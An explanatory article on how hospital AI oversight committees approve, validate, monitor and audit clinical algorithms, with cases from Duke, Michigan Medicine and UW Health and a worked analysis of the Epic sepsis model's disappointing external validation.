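# What an AI oversight committee should do: validation before launch, continuing checks and bias audits

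## What an AI oversight committee is and what it measures

An AI oversight committee is the group with authority to approve, restrict or withdraw the AI systems its organisation uses. Some organisations call it an AI governance board or council. Hospitals set up such committees for software that predicts which patients will get worse or drafts doctors' notes. Banks, employers, public agencies and AI companies have bodies that do similar work under other names. The committee decides before launch whether a system may be used. Afterwards, it checks whether the system still works and whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

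Most AI oversight committees sit at a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system on its own patients, customers, applicants or staff. The organisation that builds the system is the developer. A hospital that trains its own model is both, but more often the deployer buys from a vendor. The people responsible for the results then did not build the system and may not know what data went into it, which is much of the reason for having a committee. A developer can show that a system worked on the developer's data, but a hospital that buys it still has to find out whether it works on the hospital's own patients.

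### Members and powers

Hospitals have published more about their committees than most organisations, so much of what follows comes from health care. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed 29 published frameworks for choosing, testing and running AI in health care. The usual recommendation is a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patient representatives.

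AI oversight structures vary a good deal. CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that covers technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and mixed teams below them aim to approve or reject an idea within 30 days. The University of Technology Sydney's *AI Governance Snapshot #5*, a guide for company leaders, distinguishes between the form of a governance structure and where its authority lies, and the second matters more here.

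A deciding body can approve a system, attach conditions (such as use only on certain wards, or only if a clinician reads every output), pause it, or withdraw it. An advisory body makes a recommendation, and somebody else decides. Yale New Haven Health extended its existing oversight of digital tools and added what it calls an AI implementation advisory committee, the trade magazine HealthLeaders reported. An advisory body can work well enough, but Duke University (2024) noted that the people who make the final decision, who may be top executives or the individual business owners making the purchase, need to take its recommendations seriously.

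Approval is probably the easiest of these powers to exercise, since nobody depends on the system yet. Pausing a system that staff use every day is harder, and organisations often don't make clear who may do it. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), a commentary on US federal agencies, centres on who exactly can pause, override or suspend a system when conditions change.

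CommonSpirit's committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, but the total number of proposals is not public, so the rejection rate is unknown. The committee also dropped the vendor of an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. During contract renegotiations, the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data.

### One committee's charter

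Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's academic medical centre, set up its Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018. It was one of the first academic medical centres to establish AI governance, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *A crash course in AI*. Under the *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the sponsors of an AI tool should seek the committee's endorsement before they ask the IT department for resources or put the tool into everyday use. The co-chairs first meet the requester, check whether the hospital or one of its vendors already has something similar, and make sure reliable data exist to test the tool. The committee then votes to "endorse or defer".

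Nine units have a vote: physician informatics, the chief medical office, innovation, nursing informatics, pathology informatics, radiology informatics, ethics, IT, and quality. At least six must be present, and their vote must be unanimous. Members look for a demonstrated need, an executive sponsor, a technical owner, good documentation, and no added bias. For a new request, they can also have the tool run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should see its output.

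The hospital's lawyers, compliance staff and Office of Patient Experience are "consulting guests", who come when invited and have no vote. Patients themselves have no seat on the committee, which falls short of what the frameworks recommend.

The committee is somewhere between an advisory body and a deciding one. Sponsors "should" seek its endorsement, which is weaker than "must", and requests for money go to a different committee. But the IT department consults this committee before committing resources, and a tool that has to connect to the hospital's records needs IT's support. The committee therefore has real control over which tools are introduced, but much less over those already running. The charter gives it no power to pause or withdraw a live tool, though someone at Michigan Medicine presumably can, and sets no timetable for reviewing endorsed tools again.

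### The sequence of work

The committee's work starts with an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, which records the owner, purpose, version, risk level and review dates of each. Without an inventory, tools go unreviewed because nobody on the committee knows about them. The list can get long. CommonSpirit, for example, tracks 260 active AI tools.

A system's risk level determines how much scrutiny it gets. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which publishes free guidance for health-care organisations, sets out a rating scheme in *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). Reviewers rate a system low, medium or high risk on a series of questions. One is how close the system comes to the patient. Back-office software rates low, appointment scheduling medium, and anything a clinician uses in reaching a judgement high. Another is whether a person checks the output. The risk is low if a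 relevant expert always reviews it before anyone acts, and high if nobody does. A system also rates high if its vendor shares nothing about its training data.

The next step is validation, which tests whether the system performs well enough for its intended use. Local validation does this on the deployer's own population and data. Reviewers usually start with past records, then run a silent evaluation, in which the system processes live data but the people who would act on its output do not see it. Michigan's six months in the background were a silent evaluation. This step seems worth the extra time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes Tikhomirov and colleagues' review of 75 silent evaluations, which found that performance often dropped between the test on past records and the silent run. This may be partly because live data arrive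 late and with gaps.

An outside certificate does not replace this step for the deployer. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, now offers organisations a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, but it does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. US bank supervisors go further and expect "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts with enough skill, independence and standing to force changes.

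A good approval is specific. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease measures that rely on AI, has a usable list of what the oversight body should settle before launch:

- the intended use, the eligible patients and the prohibited uses
- the data the system depends on
- the clinician who owns it
- what staff will measure afterwards, and how often
- where to report incidents
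- how to handle updates

Many organisations also want an impact assessment by this point, which is a written analysis of whom the system could harm and how the organisation will limit that harm.

Launch often begins with a small pilot. For high-risk uses, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a rollback plan, so that staff know how to return to the old way of working.

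After launch, the committee needs to monitor the system by measuring it repeatedly against limits set in advance. The main thing to watch for is drift, a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that can make a system less accurate. Drift can occur when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to admit sicker patients. Some errors do not show up in these measurements. At Intermountain, a tool summarised a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room as saying that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Staff have to notice errors like that and have somewhere to report them.

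At longer intervals, the committee does a bias audit, which is a structured comparison of the system's results or errors across groups of people and a search for the cause of any gap. The audit helps the committee decide whether to keep, change or retire the system. Changing the system can also do harm. For example, if doctors treat the patients it flags and many recover, those patients look in the records like people who were never in danger. If a developer then retrains the system on those records, it may stop flagging similar patients. El Arab and colleagues list this among the known hazards of updating, and the system should go through validation again after any material update.

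Other specialists also examine the system. Security reviewers ask whether an outsider could break into or tamper with it, privacy reviewers ask whether the organisation may use people's data for this purpose and what the vendor may keep, and lawyers ask which laws and contract terms apply and who is liable for harm. The committee asks whether the system is accurate and fair enough to be worth using. Some organisations keep these groups separate. HealthLeaders reported that Providence, a US health system, has an AI guardrails workgroup under its chief data officer, an information protection committee under its chief information security officer and a data ethics council under its chief ethicist.

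### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have some condition. A system gives every patient a risk score and flags everyone above a cut-off. It flags 1,300 people, of whom 300 have the condition. It therefore misses 200 patients who have the condition, wrongly flags 1,000 who don't, and correctly leaves 8,500 unflagged.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
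|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,500 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. Precision (called positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 300 out of 1,300, or 23%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, here 1,000 out of 9,500, or 10.5%.

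More than three in four of the system's alerts are false, even though its false positive rate of 10.5% sounds tolerable. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so even a small share of them produces many false alerts.

Precision also depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition, the same system, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, would flag 60 true cases and about 1,040 healthy people, and its precision would fall to about 5%. This is a major reason for local validation.

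The cut-off is also a choice. A lower one would catch more of the 500 cases but set off more false alarms. The committee can't decide from statistics alone whether that is better, because it depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary alert.

Some measures are calculated from the scores themselves. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Here, that means comparing one of the 500 patients with one of the 9,500. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every true case scores higher than every non-case. Because AUROC measures ranking across all possible cut-offs, a system can have a good AUROC and still miss many patients at the cut-off the hospital uses.

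Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated system's predictions were all halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but every probability would be wrong. A hospital that treats everyone above 20% would then not treat patients whose real risk is 35%. Calibration matters for monitoring because it seems to worsen before ranking does. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Guo and colleagues that found more reports of worsening calibration over time than of worsening ranking.

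All the figures so far cover the whole population, so they can hide poor performance in a smaller group. Suppose the 500 true cases consist of a group of 400 and a group of 100. The system catches 260 of the 400 (65%) and 40 of the 100 (40%), for a total of 300 out of 500, the same 60% as before. The larger group has four times the weight in the overall figure, so if sensitivity in the smaller group fell by half, to 20%, the overall figure would only fall to 56%. A committee that watched only the overall figure might dismiss that drop as noise.

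Results for small groups are less certain. With 100 cases, chance alone can move the result by about ten points either way, so a gap of 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If there were only 10 cases and the system caught four, an auditor could not conclude much. A real gap still needs an explanation. The smaller group may get fewer of the lab tests that the system relies on, or show different symptoms.

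Auditors can compare precision and false positive rates across groups in the same way, though a system may look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Auditors in hiring often have no agreed list of "true cases" to check against, so they may instead use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

### What the published frameworks cover

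Committees will find much more guidance on planning for a clinical AI tool than on improving it later or retiring it. Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2024), in *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, sorted 25 frameworks for clinical AI by the stages they address. Planning, which includes the decision to buy, appeared in 84% of them, monitoring and evaluation in 60%, integration into daily work in 52%, and later improvement of the tool in 24%. Four of the 25 covered every stage. Khan and colleagues found no guidance on when and how to take a tool out of service. Many of the frameworks were expert opinion and had not been tested.

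Khan and colleagues' search ended in June 2022, so the picture may have changed. Hussein and colleagues, whose set runs to 2024, found monitoring and maintenance in 17 of 29 frameworks (59%), as often as any other topic. That is almost exactly the share Khan and colleagues found for monitoring and evaluation. Few frameworks in the earlier set covered the next step, acting on what was measured. Hussein and colleagues count monitoring and maintenance as one category, so we can't tell from their figures whether guidance on that step has become more common.

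The imbalance extends beyond medicine. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 226 practical tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, questionnaires and software, from across industries. Only 82 came with any evidence that someone had tried them out, and for some, the evidence was a hypothetical case study. Of the 82, 60% dealt with building the statistical model, 27% with monitoring and 23% with deployment. Only 18% were for an organisation's leaders, who would most often have to decide whether to stop a system.

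El Arab and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Andersen and colleagues examined 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. Only nine of the 39 described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three dealt with monitoring for fairness, and one of those described a method in clinical use.

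## Duke Health: a hospital committee that approves and tracks algorithms

Duke Health, the hospital system of Duke University in North Carolina, has an oversight committee that reviews a model several times between the first tests on old records and everyday use. The committee's work is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, and Duke has put some of its review forms online. Most accounts of it come from people who work at Duke, so they are good evidence of what the committee requires but weaker evidence of how well its reviews work.

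The committee's portfolio began in January 2021, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). The work seems to have started mostly as advice to project teams, with formal checkpoints and required documents added later as requests grew. This history comes from Censinet's *Building Effective AI Governance in Health Care*, a vendor's summary of a June 2026 interview with Eric Poon of Duke Health.

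### Who sits on it and what must register

Poon, the chief health information officer, long co-chaired the committee with Michael Pencina, then the medical school's vice dean for data science. In 2026, Duke Health named Poon as the committee's chair. Chris Lindsell holds Pencina's former post, whose title now includes AI.

Three subcommittees do the specialist work, and Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists their leaders as of 2025. A biostatistician and a data scientist from women's health led the Evaluation Subcommittee. Two doctors with senior posts in medical informatics led Implementation and Monitoring. The Regulatory Subcommittee had three co-chairs: the head of regulatory affairs, a university lawyer, and the director of the institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects. Duke gives its legal staff a good deal more say than Michigan Medicine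 does, where lawyers attend the equivalent committee as guests without a vote.

Duke's list doesn't include a patient either. According to *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024), health systems said that letting outsiders see a full review raises legal and logistical problems, and that few patients have the relevant expertise. Some of those systems bring in ethics staff who know patients' opinions, or consult an existing patient committee.

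Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* lists three types:

- data-driven models, which include machine learning and other statistical models
- clinical consensus models, which are formulas or rules that experts wrote from their own judgement and the literature
- standard-of-care models, which medical societies recommend or clinical guidelines include

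A points score that a doctor could work out on paper therefore has to be registered if it runs on a Duke computer. The advantage of such a broad rule is that nobody can avoid review by arguing that a tool isn't really AI.

### One model, from development to daily use

Suppose a Duke team wants to predict which patients on ordinary wards will get dangerously worse within a day. Its model would go through the four phases described in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026): model development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment. The evidence requirements below come from Duke's draft forms of May 2024 for its "fast track", and other projects may have to supply more.

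The committee judges each tool by five principles. A tool should be safe and clinically useful, work fairly for different groups of patients, suit the staff who use it, come with clear documentation and someone accountable for the tool, and comply with regulations. Because such principles are hard to apply, Duke wrote an Implementation Guide that spells out the evidence needed to meet each one. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* (2024) illustrates the guide with four technologies that Duke reviewed at different phases.

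**Model development.** The team builds the model and tests it on past patients. For Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), it must define the "baseline truth" that reviewers will compare with the model's output. For the ward model, that could be death, a move to intensive care, or a doctor's later judgement that the patient had been in danger. The choice matters because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. One widely used care-management score, for instance, was biased because its developers used health-care costs as a stand-in for illness.

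The team also has clinicians check the model against the charts of a small, representative group of patients, and explains how it will measure the effect on care. The form mentions net benefit, which in statistics usually means the true cases found minus a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on how many unnecessary alerts clinicians would accept in order to catch one more case. The example system in the previous section found 300 true cases and raised 1,000 false alarms among 10,000 patients. If clinicians would accept nine false alarms per case, each one costs a ninth of a case:

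300 − 1,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 189

The system is then worth as much as one that found 189 cases with no false alarms. If clinicians would accept only three false alarms per case found, the same model with the same accuracy scores 300 − 1,000 ÷ 3, or about −33, and the hospital would do better with no system.

If Duke buys the model instead, the sponsor provides a plan for local validation and published evidence that the tool is clinically valid or has worked elsewhere. Tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, are not exempt, and Duke asks for evidence of the clearance along with outside validation results. The sponsor of any tool must also justify the cut-off and describe what clinicians will do with each output. If the sponsor cannot say what a nurse should do after an alert, for example, the project is probably not ready to proceed.

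During **silent evaluation**, the model runs on live data, but the clinical teams get no alerts. Its predictions therefore can't affect patients' care or change the outcomes the team checks them against. After launch they can, so the team can't easily repeat this measurement.

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) comes before clinical use. The team reports safety, efficacy and fairness on new data, assesses the quality of the data feed and how much of it is missing, and submits its training materials and a fact sheet for users. It also submits a monitoring plan, which lists the measures, recommends how often to check them, and gives the criteria for updating or "sunsetting" the tool. It seems wise to write the retirement criteria at this point, before anyone relies on the tool and has more reason to make them too lenient.

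If a team finds a fairness gap here, it may be hard to be confident that a fix has closed it. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, of ways to reduce bias in health-care algorithms. Most reported success, but all 35 used past data, and none tested its method in a live clinical setting. A team that corrects its model for bias should therefore repeat the silent run on the corrected version.

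**Effectiveness evaluation.** A small group of users starts to receive the output, and the team compares the model's performance and uptake with an existing standard. For example, two wards might get the alerts while similar wards carry on as before. An accurate model can still fail at this stage if nurses ignore it or if it mostly flags patients they were already watching closely.

**General deployment.** The tool goes into normal use on a larger scale, with regular checks for drift. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) requires the tool's owners to submit another chart review and a current monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and adoption. They must also submit a new monitoring plan if the old one no longer fits, and document any change to the inputs, the screen, the recommended cut-off or the decisions the tool supports, because such a change may affect which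 regulations apply.

At each checkpoint, the project team presents its evidence, and the committee and its subcommittees respond. They can require a protocol approved by the institutional review board before clinical use. The forms set no minimum sensitivity or maximum fairness gap, so reviewers send a model back when they find the evidence incomplete or think the risks outweigh the benefit. Having no fixed thresholds is reasonable up to a point, since a miss rate that is tolerable for predicting missed appointments would be unacceptable for predicting cardiac arrest, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee treats similar models alike.

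*AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper that proposes a more automated system, criticises this reliance on judgement. It lists Duke's monitoring as "periodic human review", with drift detection "not specified". In the proposed system, software uses a statistical test to compare incoming data with earlier data, and applies fixed thresholds. Each new version of a model is then approved, approved with conditions, sent to clinicians for review, or rejected. In a trial on a sepsis model, the sixth version was approved with conditions because the data had drifted between sites. The seventh was sent to clinicians because its performance had declined relative to a fixed reference.

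The criticism is fair for the framework as a whole but less so for individual tools, since each Duke team has to propose its own measures and criteria for retiring a tool. Fixed thresholds would make the response quicker and more consistent, but choosing them would take much the same judgement that Duke's reviewers now use case by case.

Statistics will miss some failures. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't tell that an algorithm played a part. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that some health systems now send every patient-safety report that might involve AI to governance staff or an AI specialist. A team that spent a year launching a model is badly placed to decide that it should stop, and the paper recommends that, where possible, people who didn't deploy a tool should oversee it.

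### More models, and models that write

By the time of the 2022 paper, the committee was managing 52 models. That figure includes models at any phase, so it doesn't show how many were approved or in clinical use. Hussein and colleagues still cited it in 2026, and Duke Health's current programme page describes the registry without giving a count.

The workload has evidently grown. According to Censinet, Duke split the reviews among smaller teams, moved more of the work out of meetings, and set up office hours where project teams can ask what the committee will want. If reviews are slow, departments may start buying tools without telling anyone.

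Generative AI made reviews harder and more frequent. A prediction about a ward patient proves right or wrong within a day, but a draft reply to a patient can be good in some ways and bad in others. On the 2024 forms, teams are already asked to consider the effect of "hallucinations", or made-up statements in a model's output. In June 2025, Duke researchers published two methods for evaluating generative AI tools. One of them, SCRIBE, is for assessing the accuracy, fairness, coherence and resilience of ambient scribes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* (2025).

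The other study looked at how well a language model inside Epic, the electronic record system, drafts replies to patients' messages. Duke Health reported that the researchers compared clinicians' feedback with automated scores. The drafts did well on tone and readability but had gaps in completeness, which a busy doctor is less likely to notice when a reply reads well.

The committee may be the main check on such tools, since many administrative and documentation systems fall outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues point out. Nicoleta Economou, who directs the programme, says in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that the test is whether they "actually reduce workload without introducing errors".

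One product failed a test of this sort. Censinet describes a start-up that offered Duke an AI tool to summarise faxed referrals, so that schedulers could book patients with the right specialist. After settling basic security and data-handling terms, Duke ran a small pilot with little technical integration and let the schedulers judge the result. The summaries weren't good enough to save them time, and Duke did not go ahead.

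### What approval counts can show

Two other health systems have published more about their decisions. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with informal working groups for each model and later put a central committee above them. For each new application, the committee sets up a sub-committee, which tests the tool on UW Health's own data and continues to meet after launch. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) lists ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications. Deployments outnumber applications, apparently because a new version of a tool counts as another deployment.

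The model that was not deployed had performed too poorly in testing for clinical use. One of the retired models predicted unusually busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers rose, the hospital increased its normal staffing and no longer needed the predictions. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that worked but became unnecessary, not for those removed because of errors or poor performance. Their list includes no tools removed for those reasons.

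They regard the retirements and the replacement of older versions as proof that monitoring works. The replacements are decent evidence, since somebody had to measure the old version to know that the new one was better. The emergency department case is weaker, because managers would have noticed the staffing change without monitoring the model.

The committee at UC Davis Health in California had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, or 70%. UW Health's record of ten deployments and one refusal counts different things, so the lower rate at UC Davis doesn't necessarily mean its committee is stricter.

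| Health system | Published count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Health | 52 models under management (2022) | how many the committee approved, refused or sent back |
| UW Health | 10 deployments, 2 retirements, 1 non-deployment (2022) | how many proposals ended before a full review |
| UC Davis Health | 20 evaluated, 14 approved | whether the other six were refused, deferred or unfinished |
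| CommonSpirit Health | 17 proposals rejected, 260 tools in use | how many proposals there were |

Even a complete approval rate would be a poor measure of the quality of the reviews. If 14 of 20 proposals were sound, a committee that approved only those 14 would have the same approval rate as one that approved eight sound proposals and all six unsound ones.

Earlier filtering also distorts the approval rate. If staff talk sponsors out of weak ideas during office hours, the committee sees mostly good proposals and approves nearly everything. A refusal may not be final, either. Parker and colleagues write that when a committee recommends against a tool that executives consider a high priority, the executives may ask the committee to help reduce the risks, and the tool goes ahead in a modified form. That outcome could be good or bad, but it would probably be recorded as an approval.

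The counts also exclude any tool that never reached the committee. Liao and colleagues admit that this can happen at UW Health when a vendor builds AI into a larger product and doesn't market it as an algorithm. Their committee also deliberately excludes some tools, such as a model that predicts whether patients will pay. It may also exclude an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the device's AI and others have already measured its performance well.

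More informative measures would be how often approved tools performed as well in use as in the silent run, how many tools changed because of the review, and how many the committee withdrew after launch for poor performance. A committee that has withdrawn none may have excellent judgement, or it may not be checking how tools perform after launch.

### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

Duke, UW Health and UC Davis each designed their own process. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI published joint guidance for everyone else, *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements:

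1. AI policies and governance structures
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and data use protections
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
6. risk and bias assessment
7. education and training

The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to check that it works for the hospital's own population. It recommends that monitoring continue after launch and be closest for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions. It also advises hospitals to find out whether the data behind a tool represent the patients they serve and whether anyone has tested it for bias. This advice agrees with Duke's approach but is much less specific. The guidance sets no pass mark for accuracy or fairness, and a hospital could follow it with a far lighter process than Duke's four phases.

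The fifth element, "blinded" reporting, takes more than a single committee. A hospital shares a safety event without identifying itself or the patient. A fault that causes one near miss at each of 30 hospitals may look like bad luck at each one, and only a shared record would reveal the pattern. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts near misses, unsafe recommendations and worsening performance as safety events, so a hospital need not wait until a tool has injured someone before reporting a problem.

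The Joint Commission has since added its voluntary certification, which a hospital can decline without losing its accreditation. Hospitals face many more requirements and incentives for ordinary patient-safety reporting. Joyce and colleagues list Medicare's conditions of participation, accreditation itself, and payment schemes that penalise preventable harm. AI oversight has few of these so far, and the hospitals that apply for a voluntary certificate are likely to be those that already take AI oversight seriously.

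### Can small hospitals afford this?

Duke can call on biostatisticians, informatics specialists and a university law office, while a rural hospital may have only an IT manager. If using AI safely requires careful oversight, perhaps only rich hospitals will use it safely, and the rest will either go without it or trust the vendor's claims.

The evidence supports much of this worry. Parker and colleagues worked with six health systems that had established AI governance, interviewed others, and found the process resource-intensive "across the board". Some had teams of only one to three people. These small teams sometimes focused their reviews on the developer's own performance figures, IT integration, privacy and legal compliance, then judged local performance by asking users during a pilot or checked it only after launch. Local validation was thus one of the first checks they skipped or postponed,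 though a vendor's figures can't replace it, as hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis model.

A cheaper approach is to add AI questions to a committee that already reviews software, though somebody still has to run the tests. Parker and colleagues found health systems that do this and train the existing members, and they think it is more likely where money is short. They advise adding a reviewer with technical knowledge of AI.

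Outside help can supply some of the missing skill. The Health AI Partnership offers technical assistance and peer learning to safety-net providers, which mainly treat poor and uninsured patients. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes its programme, which covers eight decision points in adopting and overseeing a tool. Parker and colleagues also call for shared templates and government support, because the health systems they spoke to did not think volunteer efforts could sustain the work for long.

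A small hospital can also be selective about which tools it buys. Duke's fax pilot needed little integration, and the schedulers who would have used the tool judged it. A hospital with two staff to spare could test an administrative tool this way. That kind of test would not be enough for a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and a hospital that can't test or monitor such a model has good reason not to buy it yet.

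Part of the problem is that small hospitals have few patients, and more money would not solve that. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 60%. A hospital that tests it on 500 true cases will usually measure sensitivity to within about four points. With 25 cases, the result could easily be off by 19 points, so the hospital could not tell a good model from a poor one. Twenty such hospitals could pool their cases to match the large hospital's precision, but the pooled figure might hide a single hospital where the model fails.

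## The Epic sepsis model: testing accuracy on local patients

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a severe reaction to an infection. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Antibiotics work best when they start early, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software that warns them. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic record software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using data already in the record. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

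Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and its information sheet gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which came inside software they already had, and federal rules did little to slow adoption. At one of these hospitals, Michigan Medicine, the doctor and researcher Karandeep Singh became chair of a committee overseeing machine learning, according to Healthcare Innovation, which drew on a report in Wired. The hospital had licensed the model, but nobody independent had validated it.

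### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their own test in June 2021. It was an external validation, meaning the patients came from outside the organisations whose data the developer had used. It was also a local validation for Michigan, but results at other hospitals could still differ.

The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 6.6%. The researchers identified cases with criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and used scores from before the onset of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At Michigan's cut-off of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its precision was 12%.

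The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, or about 6,900. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

6,900 ÷ 843 ≈ 8

A clinician who assessed each patient once, at the first alert, would therefore see about eight patients for every one with sepsis. Singh gives the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 instead, but that doesn't match the counts. A clinician who reassessed patients every time the score passed the cut-off, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, would make 109 assessments per case.

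Even eight is generous to the model, because clinicians had already spotted many of those patients. The researchers also checked who received antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis or within three hours after it. Their figures imply roughly this split of the 2,552 cases:

| | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 660 | 183 | 843 |
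| Model did not | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |

An alert could have helped most with the 867 patients in the second column, whom clinicians did not treat in time. The model flagged 183 of them (21%), compared with 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated in time. The hospital had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the cut-off of 6 was low and suited to a rapid response team, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms, but at 6 the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The cut-off was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The objection can't explain the drop in AUROC to 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

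Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked "the required validation". Epic thereby conceded that a hospital has to test the model before relying on it, whether or not its criticism of the study is fair.

The dispute over the definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases, so the model had learned to predict only the cases that clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them. A later study by Cull and colleagues, which also relied on diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure therefore seems to have been accurate, but for a less useful definition of sepsis.

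The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured accuracy a good deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits using three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the international consensus definition (Sepsis-3), and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. An accuracy figure for a sepsis model therefore means little unless the vendor says which definition it used.

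Other hospitals also got weak results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the model's first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. One of the three, by Lyons and colleagues, covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72, so the model was nearly useless at some hospitals and mediocre at best. A hospital could not have learned from Michigan's paper where it fell in that range.

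### Scores from before treatment

Suppose a patient becomes feverish and confused at 2:00. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 2:10. The first version of the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the patient's score jumps at 2:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:55. This would count as 35 minutes' warning from the model, even though the doctor had already ordered antibiotics 10 minutes before the score rose.

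Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They tested the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The strictest test used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

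| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

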